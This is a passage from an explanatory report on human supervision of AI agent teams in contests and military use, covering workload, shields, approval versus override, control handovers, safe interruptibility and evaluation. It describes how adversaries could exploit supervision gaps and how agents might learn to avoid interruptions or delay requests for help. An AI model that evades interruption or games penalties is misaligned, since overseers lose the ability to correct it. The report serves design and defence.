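Field exercises have involved far more than five robots. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme to develop large swarms of air and ground vehicles for use in cities. One team designed its system for a single operator with up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Another team tested a system at five urban training ranges over four years, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) examines whether one operator could use it to command more than 150 vehicles.

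*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) used the exercises to study the commander's workload. Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, according to Oregon State University. In the final exercise, which had more than 100 vehicles, the researchers also used physiological sensors.

Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind.

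These results do not contradict the formula, because the commanders chose plays and made minor adjustments, much as the operators in RoboFlag could, instead of driving or correcting each vehicle. If one play directs 20 vehicles, a person who can manage five plays can direct 100. The formula then limits the number of plays, and how many vehicles each play can direct depends on how well the vehicles work without help.

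Command by play makes individual vehicles harder to supervise. A commander who sees that a group of 20 has reached its building may not notice that one vehicle is pointing a weapon at a civilian. The brief overloads also matter more in a contest than they did in the exercises, because an opponent could cause one and then attack. A report every ten minutes could easily miss a three-minute overload, so a team needs continuous measurements to detect one.

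### Why supervisors miss failures

People can miss a failure even when they have only a few things to watch. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught failures well whether or not the system's reliability varied.

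The experiment had no learned agent or adversary, but a patient opponent would want the situation it describes. When an agent performs steadily for an hour, its supervisor has little reason to keep checking. If the opponent then triggers a weakness, the agent fails when the supervisor least expects it. The result is also a reason not to have the same person supervise agents and play a character, as people do in *Honor of Kings*.

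According to a commentary in Just Security, people may defer to a military AI system even when other evidence contradicts it, particularly under pressure. Apart from such over-reliance, a supervisor can miss an error because every source on the screen contains the same error.

In 2026, a missile strike on a school in Iran killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports an argument by the technology scholar Kevin Baker that the strike resulted from outdated information in Maven, a US military system that identifies targets. The site had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. If Baker is right, a person who checked the recommendation against Maven's own data would have seen a military target and approved it. An adversary could cause the same error deliberately by tampering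 with the database.

To correct that error, the supervisor needed a recent photograph, or another source independent of the database, and enough time to look at it; greater vigilance would not have been enough.

### When explanations help

Designers often have agents explain themselves to try to help supervisors. But an explanation takes time to read, so it increases the number of agents one person can manage only if it saves more time than it takes. In the example with a 15-second interaction time, an explanation that adds five seconds reduces the limit from five agents to four. One that saves three seconds overall raises it to six (60 ÷ 12 + 1).

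Two sets of experiments by Paleja and colleagues found that explanations have both benefits and drawbacks. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), people worked with a robot on a cooperative task in the game *Minecraft*. Explanations helped them understand what the robot was doing. Novices benefited even though the extra information burdened them, but experts performed worse with explanations than without. Experts probably had less to learn from the explanations and still had to attend to them.

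In 2024, the researchers gave 50 people teammates for the cooking game Overcooked. Teams improved more when the person could read the agent's decision rules and change them between games than when the person could only read them. But teams with opaque neural networks performed better overall, and a simple hand-written teammate beat every learned one. Making an agent readable had limited how well it could play. Neither set of experiments had an opponent, so they cannot show whether readable rules would have helped people catch an agent that somebody had deceived.

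Explaining an agent before play avoids some of the burden during play. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues tested this approach in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) with 60 people in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Each person flew one aircraft and could direct a second, flown by an agent that followed hand-written rules. The team had four minutes to identify targets and the weapons of hostile ones. To identify a weapon, an aircraft had to fly within its range, and the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the person's.

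One group read a six-page description of the agent, another practised with it, and a third did neither. Those who read the description adopted good strategies fastest, such as sending the sturdier aircraft to inspect weapons. They were also more cautious, which kept them from reaching high scores. Those who practised took more risks and experimented more, but reported understanding less about how the agent worked.

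In interviews, participants most valued knowing how the agent chose its targets and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found the two formulas behind its automatic choices too complicated to use during play. A supervisor in a contest would probably benefit from knowing the same things about an agent's choices and abilities, especially the conditions in which it fails. The enemy weapons in this game did not adapt, so the study does not show whether the cautious group would have done better against an opponent that set traps for bold players.

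Since a compromised agent's explanations may be false, a supervisor also needs information from other sources, such as testers' pre-contest list of the agent's known weaknesses. That list would be very useful to an opponent who obtained it.

### Shields as supervision at machine speed

A shield checks every action automatically, so it can stop a collision that is a fifth of a second away, which is too soon for any person to intervene. It needs a rule, a way to check actions against the rule, and a safe action to substitute when the check fails.

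*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to several agents that move at the same time. For example, a blue robot and an orange robot stand on neighbouring squares and must not collide. If blue chooses to stay and orange chooses to move into blue's square, the shield changes orange's action to "stay". It leaves blue's action alone because it changes as few actions as it can. Orange also loses a point, which helps it learn not to try the move again.

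An agent can be in a position from which it cannot avoid a later collision, so the shield must look more than one move ahead. The researchers therefore treat safety as a game between the shield and its surroundings. Before training, software finds every situation from which the shield can keep to the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do, as long as they behave in ways the designers' model allows. The shield then blocks any combination of actions that would lead outside this set.

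In the largest experiments, four simulated agents had to reach their targets without hitting one another. The table gives the average number of collisions in 20,000 training episodes.

| Arrangement of starts and targets | Without a shield | With shields |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 207 | 0 |
| Antipodal | 14,419 | 0 |

All the agents lost a point for each collision, but this penalty alone did not prevent collisions. In the antipodal arrangement, the agents without a shield earned more reward than the shielded ones. In separate tests with two agents, raising the penalty did not guarantee an end to collisions, and on two maps it led one type of agent to give up on reaching the target.

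Shields become much harder to compute as a team grows. With five possible actions each, two agents have 25 combinations of actions and four have 625. On the two-agent maps, the researchers could not build a single shield for more than two agents. For the four-agent tests, they divided the area among several shields, and an agent needed permission from both shields to cross from one part to another.

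Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, avoided this problem by checking only the situation that the agents are about to enter. Their shield repeats the following procedure at every step:

1. It predicts where the agents will be if they all follow their learned policies for one more step.
2. From there, it simulates what would happen if they all braked as hard as possible. If everyone could stop safely, the shield allows the step.
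3. If some agents could not, it makes those agents brake now and repeats the check, because a braking agent may get in another's way.
4. If no combination passes, every agent brakes.

Each step represents 0.025 seconds, so the shield makes 40 rounds of checks per simulated second. With four agents and four obstacles, the learned policies alone kept an agent safe for a whole episode less than half the time. With the shield, every agent was safe in every episode, but agents reached their goals less often. This was particularly true in teams of four, where agents got in one another's way more and so probably had to brake more.

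Neither shielding study included people or an opponent. Zhang and colleagues proved that their shield is safe if the model of how everything moves is correct and contains no randomness, but an opponent could make a move that the model leaves out. In their simulation, the obstacles stay still, so an agent that has stopped safely remains safe.

Suppose a robot travelling at 2 metres per second can stop in one second, after covering 1 metre. The shield allows it to approach a wall 1.5 metres away, because it could still stop half a metre short. If the obstacle is instead an enemy vehicle that suddenly drives towards the robot at the same speed, they collide in less than half a second. Even if the robot had stopped in time, the enemy could ram it.

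Designers can add this danger to the model by assuming that an enemy vehicle may drive at full speed in any direction. The shield will then need much more space, and the agents will brake more often. An opponent could also exploit this by driving at the agents to pin them in place.

The rule may also be incomplete. A shield that only prevents collisions will allow an agent to shell a neutral tank or block the road to a hospital. Adding a rule about neutral tanks helps only if the shield can identify them, and it usually relies on the same sensors as the agents. If an adversary makes a neutral tank look hostile, the shield will allow an agent to shell it, even though it applies the rule correctly.

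A shield can handle fast and well-defined dangers, so a supervisor should be able to safely leave an agent alone for longer. The supervisor can then look for dangers that the shield's rule omits. The shield should also report what it blocks, since a sudden run of blocked actions may be an early sign that an opponent is provoking the agents.

### Approval or override

Approval before action and supervision with override differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

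| | Approval before action | Supervision with override |
|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The agent does not act | The agent acts |
| Speed | No faster than the person can check | As fast as the agent |
| What the person can judge | A proposal and the evidence that comes with it | Behaviour as it unfolds |
| How an adversary benefits | Delay while proposals wait, or hasty approval | Distraction, or a blocked command |

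Suppose agents make 12 proposals a minute and a proper check takes 15 seconds. The person supervising them can check four proposals a minute, while the other eight wait. If the supervisor tries to keep up, each proposal gets only five seconds. The supervisor is still recorded as having made every decision, but the checks are too short to catch most errors.

Override lets the agents keep working, but the supervisor has to choose which actions to examine. That choice depends on what looks suspicious, and a skilled adversary will try to make a harmful action look routine. Override is also a poor safeguard for irreversible actions, such as firing a shell.

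If only three of the 12 proposals could cause lasting harm and the team requires approval just for those, the approver has 20 seconds for each, and the agents can carry out the other nine under supervision. This depends on sorting the proposals correctly. Sorting them by a rule written in advance is safer than relying on an agent's own estimate of the harm, which an adversary may have distorted.

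Waiting for human approval is sometimes more dangerous than letting an agent act. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, a defence system that waits for a person may fire too late. Teams need to decide in advance which actions an agent may take without approval in an emergency, and should expect opponents to stage false emergencies to avoid the approval step.

### What the US military said in 2026

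In October 2026, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop." Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that military personnel watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Each team of agents also checks in with the human team every day.

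Granting autonomy one task at a time is sensible because the board can consider how an agent performed on that task. For tasks that an adversary might target, the board would also need results from adversarial tests.

Agents' speed makes the daily checks harder. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent does about three months of human work between daily check-ins. People cannot review all of that in detail, so being "in the loop" must sometimes mean something looser than approving each step.

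Critics made a similar point about targeting at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress in September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. In Ukraine, AI had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter asking Congress to require "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

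The Pentagon's case rests on speed and the chain of command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the military had to stay ahead and that AI gave it an advantage in "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). A slower force may lose people while it waits for a decision. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

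The official cited Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. As Oliverio describes it, the 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That wording could allow a person to supervise a weapon and override it when needed, and does not clearly require a person to approve every shot.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, while "maintaining rigorous oversight". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

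A Senate committee approved a defence bill that would write the 2023 policy into law and that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Zaza Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal, supported the measure but thought that without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

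The official's statement and Mysyshyn's criticism can both be true. A person can approve every strike and be legally responsible for it, yet have too little time or information to catch a mistake. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by planting wrong recommendations in realistic exercises run at full operational speed, then publishing how many wrong and how many good recommendations operators reject.

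## Handing control over and taking it back

Ordering an agent to hold fire takes only a moment, but an operator who takes over the agent's tank has to drive it. At first the operator may not know where the tank is heading or who is shooting at it, and nobody is watching the other agents. An opponent who can tell that a handover is under way has a good reason to attack then.

### A procedure for handover

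Much of the evidence on handovers comes from cars that drive themselves in some conditions and require the driver to take over in others. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The car reaches a situation it cannot handle, issues a takeover request and starts a fallback action such as slowing down. The driver puts the phone away, works out what is happening and begins to steer or brake. The time budget runs from the request to the moment the driver must be in effective control.

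A team in a contest could use a similar procedure, with extra steps because it has several units and an opponent who may interfere with its messages:

1. The team agrees on triggers before the contest. Examples are sensors that disagree, a situation unlike any in testing, or a shield that suddenly blocks many actions.
2. The operator may take control at any time without the agent's consent. The agent may request a handover, but it keeps control until somebody accepts.
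3. The request names the unit, the danger, the agent's current action and the time left.
4. The operator accepts by repeating the unit and the danger, and the screen shows that the answer has reached the agent.
5. Meanwhile, the agent follows a fallback plan that testers have already checked, such as driving to cover without firing.
6. To return control, the operator states the current orders and any areas to avoid. The agent takes over again only if the original trigger has gone.

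Having a hand on the controls doesn't show that an operator has accepted control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite evidence that the time people take to get their hands and feet ready changes little across situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. Even a deliberate input doesn't prove that the driver has understood the danger. Having the operator repeat the request takes a second or two, but it can reveal a misunderstanding, such as looking at the wrong tank.

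The fallback matters most when no human responds. International rules for automated lane keeping require a car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond. Stopping is often reasonable on a road, but a tank that stops in the open is an easy target. An opponent who learns what triggers the fallback could also activate it to send the tanks into hiding, so testers should let a trained opponent attack the fallback too.

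Returning control to the agent is also harder against an opponent. A driver who has steered around a crashed car is past the hazard, but an opponent can follow the tank, wait for the agent to resume control and repeat the attack. If the operator cannot tell what went wrong, giving the agent a different task may be safer.

### When a handover costs more than it saves

In a simple model with invented figures, an agent in trouble loses 3 points a second, while a person in control would lose only 1. The transfer takes 8 seconds, during which the team loses 5 points a second because neither the agent nor the person is playing well. Handing over therefore reduces the total loss only if the trouble would last more than 16 seconds from the start of the transfer.

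If T seconds of play remain, leaving the agent in control loses 3T points. A handover loses 5 points per second during the 8-second transfer and 1 point per second after that, for a total of 40 + (T − 8) = T + 32 points. The handover loses fewer points when T + 32 is less than 3T, which is when more than 16 seconds of play remain.

For other figures, the threshold is

threshold = transfer time × (loss during transfer − person's loss) ÷ (agent's loss − person's loss)

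where each loss is in points per second. The formula applies if the person does better than the agent and the transfer finishes before play ends. The table keeps the agent's loss at 3 points a second.

| Situation | Transfer time | Loss per second during transfer | Person's loss per second afterwards | Handover pays if more than this remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack on the transfer | 8 s | 5 | 1 | 16 s |
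| Opponent attacks during the transfer | 8 s | 9 | 1 | 32 s |
| Opponent delays the transfer | 12 s | 5 | 1 | 24 s |
| Opponent does both | 12 s | 9 | 1 | 48 s |
| Opponent also puts pressure on the person afterwards | 12 s | 9 | 2 | 84 s |
| Agent follows a good fallback, with no attack | 8 s | 3 | 1 | 8 s |

An operator who ignores the opponent can therefore make things worse by taking control. With 20 seconds left, the team loses 60 points if the agent stays in control and 52 if the operator takes over without being attacked. If the opponent attacks during the handover, the team loses 84. Because the handover saves 8 points without an attack and an attack adds 32 to the loss, the handover is worthwhile on average only if the chance of an attack is below 25%.

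In the last row of the table, a fallback that keeps losses at 3 points a second during the transfer halves the original threshold, even though the person takes just as long to get ready. The team can also hide the transfer, for example by keeping the tank from stopping abruptly when it requests help.

The calculation concerns points, so an operator should not use it to decide whether to prevent serious harm. If an agent is about to shell a neutral tank, the operator should immediately order it to hold fire and then decide who should drive.

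### How long people take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, measured from a request or a critical event to the driver's intervention. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

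To find out what caused the differences, the researchers compared conditions within the same experiments.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Handheld device in use | 1.33 s slower |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request to take over instead of no request | 0.58 s faster |
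| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone* | 1.41 s faster |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 s slower |

*\* Based on five or fewer studies.*

Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position, so the effect of the time budget is not a reason to give them less time. In some experiments, drivers with short budgets and high workloads responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. A fast takeover can therefore be a sign of an emergency, and rewarding operators for speed might encourage them to act before they understand the situation.

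The average also hides the slow responses that cause accidents. Takeover times have a long upper tail, and the experiments often left out people who never responded. Suppose an operator takes 3 seconds in 19 handovers out of 20 and 12 seconds in the other. The average is 3.45 seconds, and a 7-second budget is long enough 95% of the time. But if the slow response happens whenever the operator is typing an order to another agent, an opponent who notices this can time every attack to coincide with it.

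Later work has moved away from seeking one time budget that suits everybody. In the studies that Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed, suggested budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice, although the experiment that popularised it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. The review also cites data on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers. Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 analysis used a real car, so its figures may not predict times on the road.

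The same researchers ran a driving-simulator experiment with 57 people, described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Each person took over nine times at 100 kilometres an hour to avoid a collision ahead. Across takeovers, the researchers varied the traffic, from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the difficulty of the task drivers did before the takeover request, which was to track the position of a box on a screen.

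Drivers had about seven seconds between the request to take over and reaching the obstacle. In denser traffic they braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Results were best when drivers had about five to six seconds left after their first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, a driver predicted to need 3 seconds would get 8.5.

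Because the time budget was fixed, the drivers with five to six seconds left were those who had responded within one or two seconds, and they may also have been more skilled or more alert. Giving slower drivers more time might therefore help them less than the comparison suggests. The drivers' own preferences support a fairly stable buffer, but the researchers still need to test budgets that adapt to the driver.

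Several causes of delay probably carry over to contests, so an operator should get an audible or vibrating request, have free hands and practise handovers beforehand. The response times are less likely to carry over. A driver is already sitting in the car and can look through the windscreen, while an operator may have to find one drone among six on a map. The obstacle in the driving experiment also did not move, but an opponent can move closer as soon as the request goes out, so 8.5 seconds of available time may shrink to 4 while the operator reads the message.

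### Learning when to switch

Instead of writing the triggers by hand, designers can train a program to decide who should be in control. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, developed a method for this. At each step, a switching policy puts either the machine or the person fully in charge, unlike blended control, which merges their actions. It tries to minimise the sum, over all steps, of

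cost of events + cost of the current controller + cost of switching

The cost of events covers outcomes such as hitting a car. The cost of the controller can represent the effort a person spends on driving, and the cost of switching represents the extra mental load of each transfer of control. Without a switching cost, the policy might change controllers at nearly every step for tiny gains.

Suppose that in heavy traffic the team loses 4 points per step when the machine drives and 3 when the person drives, of which 2.5 are for the driving and 0.5 for the person's effort. Each switch loses another 2 points. Over n steps, the team loses 4n points if the machine stays in control and 3n + 4 if the person takes over and then hands control back. Switching is therefore better only if the heavy traffic will last more than four steps. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in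 the handover example.

The method has to learn how well each controller drives and how the road changes. It keeps a range of plausible estimates for both and chooses the switching policy that would perform best if the most favourable estimates were true. Relying on favourable estimates leads it to try controllers it has little data on, and the new data correct the estimate if a controller drives worse than expected. Trying such controllers is useful in a simulator but could be dangerous with a real vehicle.

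Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane road, in episodes of ten steps. The penalty was 2 points for driving on grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The machine had learned to drive on roads without other cars. The "human" was a program that estimated the penalty for each of the next three squares, with random errors, and chose the square with the lowest estimate. This program drove better than the machine in heavy traffic and worse in light traffic.

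After enough practice, the switching policy let the machine drive in light traffic and switched to the simulated human as traffic grew heavier. It used the human more often when switching and human control carried no penalty. Over 20,000 episodes, the gap between its average penalty per step and that of the best possible switching policy shrank towards zero. The gap did not shrink when either driver worked alone.

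For a single team, the new method and a standard learning method did about equally well. The new method did clearly better when ten teams with different simulated drivers used the same kind of road, because the teams could pool what they learned about traffic while keeping separate estimates of each driver. An organisation with many operators might benefit in the same way.

The experiment had no real people and no adversary. The simulated driver took over instantly and drove as well after a switch as before it. The researchers acknowledge that people often change their behaviour when control switches, and the takeover studies show how much the first few seconds can matter. A better model would make the person's driving depend on how long they had been in control.

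An opponent would also undermine the mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the environment follows fixed probabilities. If the policy always switched to a person when many vehicles were nearby, an opponent could send decoys to force a switch and then attack during the transfer. Training the policy against such opponents might help only partly, as it did with KataGo.

### How interruptions can distort learning

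An agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it may learn to avoid the interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars receive a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for driving too close to the vehicle ahead.

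Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, since the delays are worse than the small penalty for doing so. Later, Adam wants to slow down on a snowy road, but the way the cars have learned to drive makes him afraid to use his brakes, even though they still work.

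In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a single agent as safely interruptible if, roughly, interruptions during training do not prevent it from learning the policy that would be best without them. This definition does not extend easily to teams, because the best policy for each agent depends on what the others do, and the team may never settle on a best combination. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set two conditions for the learning process. Agents must keep trying every action in every situation, even when they are interrupted, and what they learn from a given situation and action must not depend on how often people interrupt.

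Whether agents meet the second condition depends on what they can observe. In a simple game, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. If an operator forces the second agent to choose 1 in 80% of rounds, and it chooses at random in the rest, the first agent earns an average of 0.9 points for choosing 1 and 0.1 for choosing 0. If the first agent sees only its own choices, it learns that 1 is much better, although both choices would earn an average of 0.5 without interruptions.

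An agent that sees both choices avoids this error. It can record that the choices earn a point only when they match, which is true however often the operator intervenes. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such agents meet their definition if they explore enough and use a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation.

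Agents that see only their own actions must receive a signal after each step showing whether anyone on the team was interrupted, and they must discard the steps where this happened. In the example, the first agent would then learn only from the 20% of rounds in which its teammate chose freely, and would correctly value both choices at 0.5.

Discarding data can introduce a new error if designers choose which steps to discard based on their outcomes. If they deleted every step that ended in a crash, the agents would learn that crashes never happen. The proof avoids this by assuming that, given the situation and the actions, the outcome is unrelated to whether an interruption occurred. Real operators may break this assumption, for example by intervening when they see a danger that is missing from the agents' data.

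The proofs also require a finite number of situations and actions, and agents that can see the full state of the game. They cover agents that learn with lookup tables, but most agents in this field use neural networks, which may learn too much from the situations that interruptions put them in. Even when the conditions hold, interruptions can make some situations more common, which can steer the team towards one set of habits over another. The result is therefore more useful for designing training than as a guarantee for a team in TanksWorld.

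Freezing the agents' policies before a contest prevents them from learning to avoid the operator during play. But developers may later train new versions on the match records, so those records should mark every interruption. Otherwise, an adversary could use interruptions to teach the new versions bad habits. In the example of the two cars, a malicious Adam could brake in a pattern that trains Bob's car to drive dangerously.

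Penalties for requesting help carry a similar risk. An agent that loses points for every handover may learn to wait until the person has too little time to respond. Testers can check for this by comparing how early the agent asks for help with and without the penalty.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Handover is hard in air combat because a few seconds can decide a fight. In 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent that finished second among eight finalists. The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none.

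The agent had three learned policies. One manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent, another took aggressive shots, and the third took more cautious ones. A separate network chose among them 10 times a second, and the chosen policy adjusted the aircraft's controls 50 times a second, both too fast for a person to approve each decision.

Each of these policies had learned to stay above the minimum altitude, but switching between them could still be dangerous. One policy might begin a dive that it could pull out of, but the next might take over with too little height to recover. Pope and colleagues penalized the selector for flying too low so that it wouldn't learn risky combinations. A person who takes over from an agent could face the same problem, so testers need to check the transfer even if both controllers are safe alone.

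The trials did not test teamwork, because the human pilot was an opponent. They are also weak evidence about real combat, because the agent received the other aircraft's exact position, speed and heading, with no sensor errors. When the agent ran on a different type of graphics processor, rounding differences of about one part in a million sometimes grew until it lost a fight it would otherwise have won. The team dealt with this by cutting off the numbers after a few decimal places.

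The wider DARPA programme went on to fly full-scale aircraft. In 2023, learned agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. A flight in which nobody takes over cannot show whether the safety pilot would have noticed a subtle failure in time.

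Uncrewed aircraft have no safety pilot aboard. In 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an uncrewed MQ-20 in a demonstration, and the US Air Force began flying prototypes of uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany crewed fighters. A pilot flying one aircraft can hardly fly another by hand, so taking back control would probably mean giving the uncrewed aircraft a new plan or ordering it to leave. As of late 2026, there appear to be no published measurements of how quickly pilots can do this under attack, or of how often these commands get through when an opponent jams the radio.

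Control can also pass from a person to a machine in an emergency. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began adding to its F-16s in 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system, which uses no machine learning, takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. By the time of the paper, it had been credited with saving 13 pilots.

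The system's designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, so it waits until after a pilot would normally pull up. This delay makes false activations less likely. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so an adversary who could cause one false activation might remove the protection from many later flights.

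The designers' order of priorities suits a system that takes control for a few seconds to deal with one well-defined danger. It would be harder to justify letting a learned agent take over because it rates the pilot's tactics as poor, since it may have inferred the pilot's purpose incorrectly. In that case, the agent should normally use the request procedure, and the pilot should be able to decline.

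### Trust in an optionally piloted aircraft

In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how willing crews were to leave a machine in control. They used a two-seat plane with an autonomous flight system from Ribbit, a Canadian company that employed most of the researchers. The plane could taxi, take off, fly and land with a safety pilot aboard or with supervision from the ground.

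Two pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos alongside flight data from about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. They then estimated how much they had trusted the system and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. In this model, a person takes over when their trust falls below the required level.

| Phase of flight | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|
| Taxi | Needed little trust, but pilots sometimes took over because the system was slow |
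| Takeoff | Needed more trust as speed rose; the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Trust grew as the system flew more precisely and smoothly than the pilot |
| Landing | Needed more trust than in any other phase |

A count of interventions is a poor measure of safety. During taxi, for example, an impatient pilot may take over from a system that is working properly. Pilots also accepted larger and faster test oscillations when they flew the plane themselves, even though they knew the system had finer control.

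The people who rated their trust had run the original tests and gave their ratings afterwards, so hindsight may have influenced their answers. Only five people gave ratings, and there was no adversary. The company kept technical details confidential, so it is unclear how much of the system was learned. The videos are stronger evidence than the ratings because they show where the pilots' hands were.

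Keeping a hand over the switch shortens the physical part of a takeover, but the pilot still has to recognise the problem. An opponent might wait to act until the cruise phase, when the pilot's hand has moved away. Tests should include unexpected failures during quiet periods, and record both when the pilot reaches for the switch and when they have the aircraft under control.

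## Judging whether the team is safe enough to use

Operators may be wrong to trust their agents, so whoever approves a human-machine team needs test results as well as the operators' opinions. A win rate alone is not enough because it does not show whether the people or the agents would have done better by themselves, or how much harm the team did while winning.

### The three-way comparison

At a minimum, testers should evaluate people alone, agents alone, and the full team against the same opponents, and report harm as well as the win rate.

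| Who played | Matches won | Matches with harm to neutral parties |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40% | 2% |
| Agents alone | 60% | 9% |
| Team | 55% | 3% |

The team gain is the team's win rate minus the higher of the win rates for people alone and agents alone, or 55 − 60 = −5 percentage points. A developer who compared the team only with people could truthfully report a 15-point improvement without revealing that the agents won more often by themselves.

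The team may still be the better choice once harm is considered. Compared with the agents alone, it loses five more matches in every 100 but causes harm in six fewer. If the limit on harmful matches is 4%, the agents alone fail. The team and people alone both pass, and the team wins more often. If the limit is 2.5%, only people alone pass.

*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared human, AI and mixed teams in a simulation with no adversary. Teams of three sent police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies in a fictional city. Ten teams were all human, ten were all AI, and 20 were mixed. The mixed teams scored higher than the human teams but lower than the AI teams, so their team gain was negative. Members of mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than members of human teams did, even though the mixed teams performed better,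 so ratings like these cannot replace measured results.

To find out where a gain or loss comes from, testers can count who corrected whom. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that a positive gain depends on each side's ability to correct the other's errors. If the team always accepts an answer on which the person and the agent agree, then

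team − agent alone = agent's errors that the person corrected − agent's right answers that the person overrode

Suppose the agent is right in 85 of 100 decisions and the person in 70. Both are right in 60, only the agent in 25 and only the person in 10. The team follows the agent in 22 of those 25 and the person in 4 of those 10, so it gets 60 + 22 + 4 = 86 right, one more than the agent alone. The person corrected four of the agent's errors but overrode three of its right answers. If an opponent caused two more wrong overrides, the team would get 84 right and do worse than the agent alone.

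In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which people may be less likely to correct an algorithm that performs much better than they do. A better agent can therefore improve the team's overall result but reduce the team's gain over the agent alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

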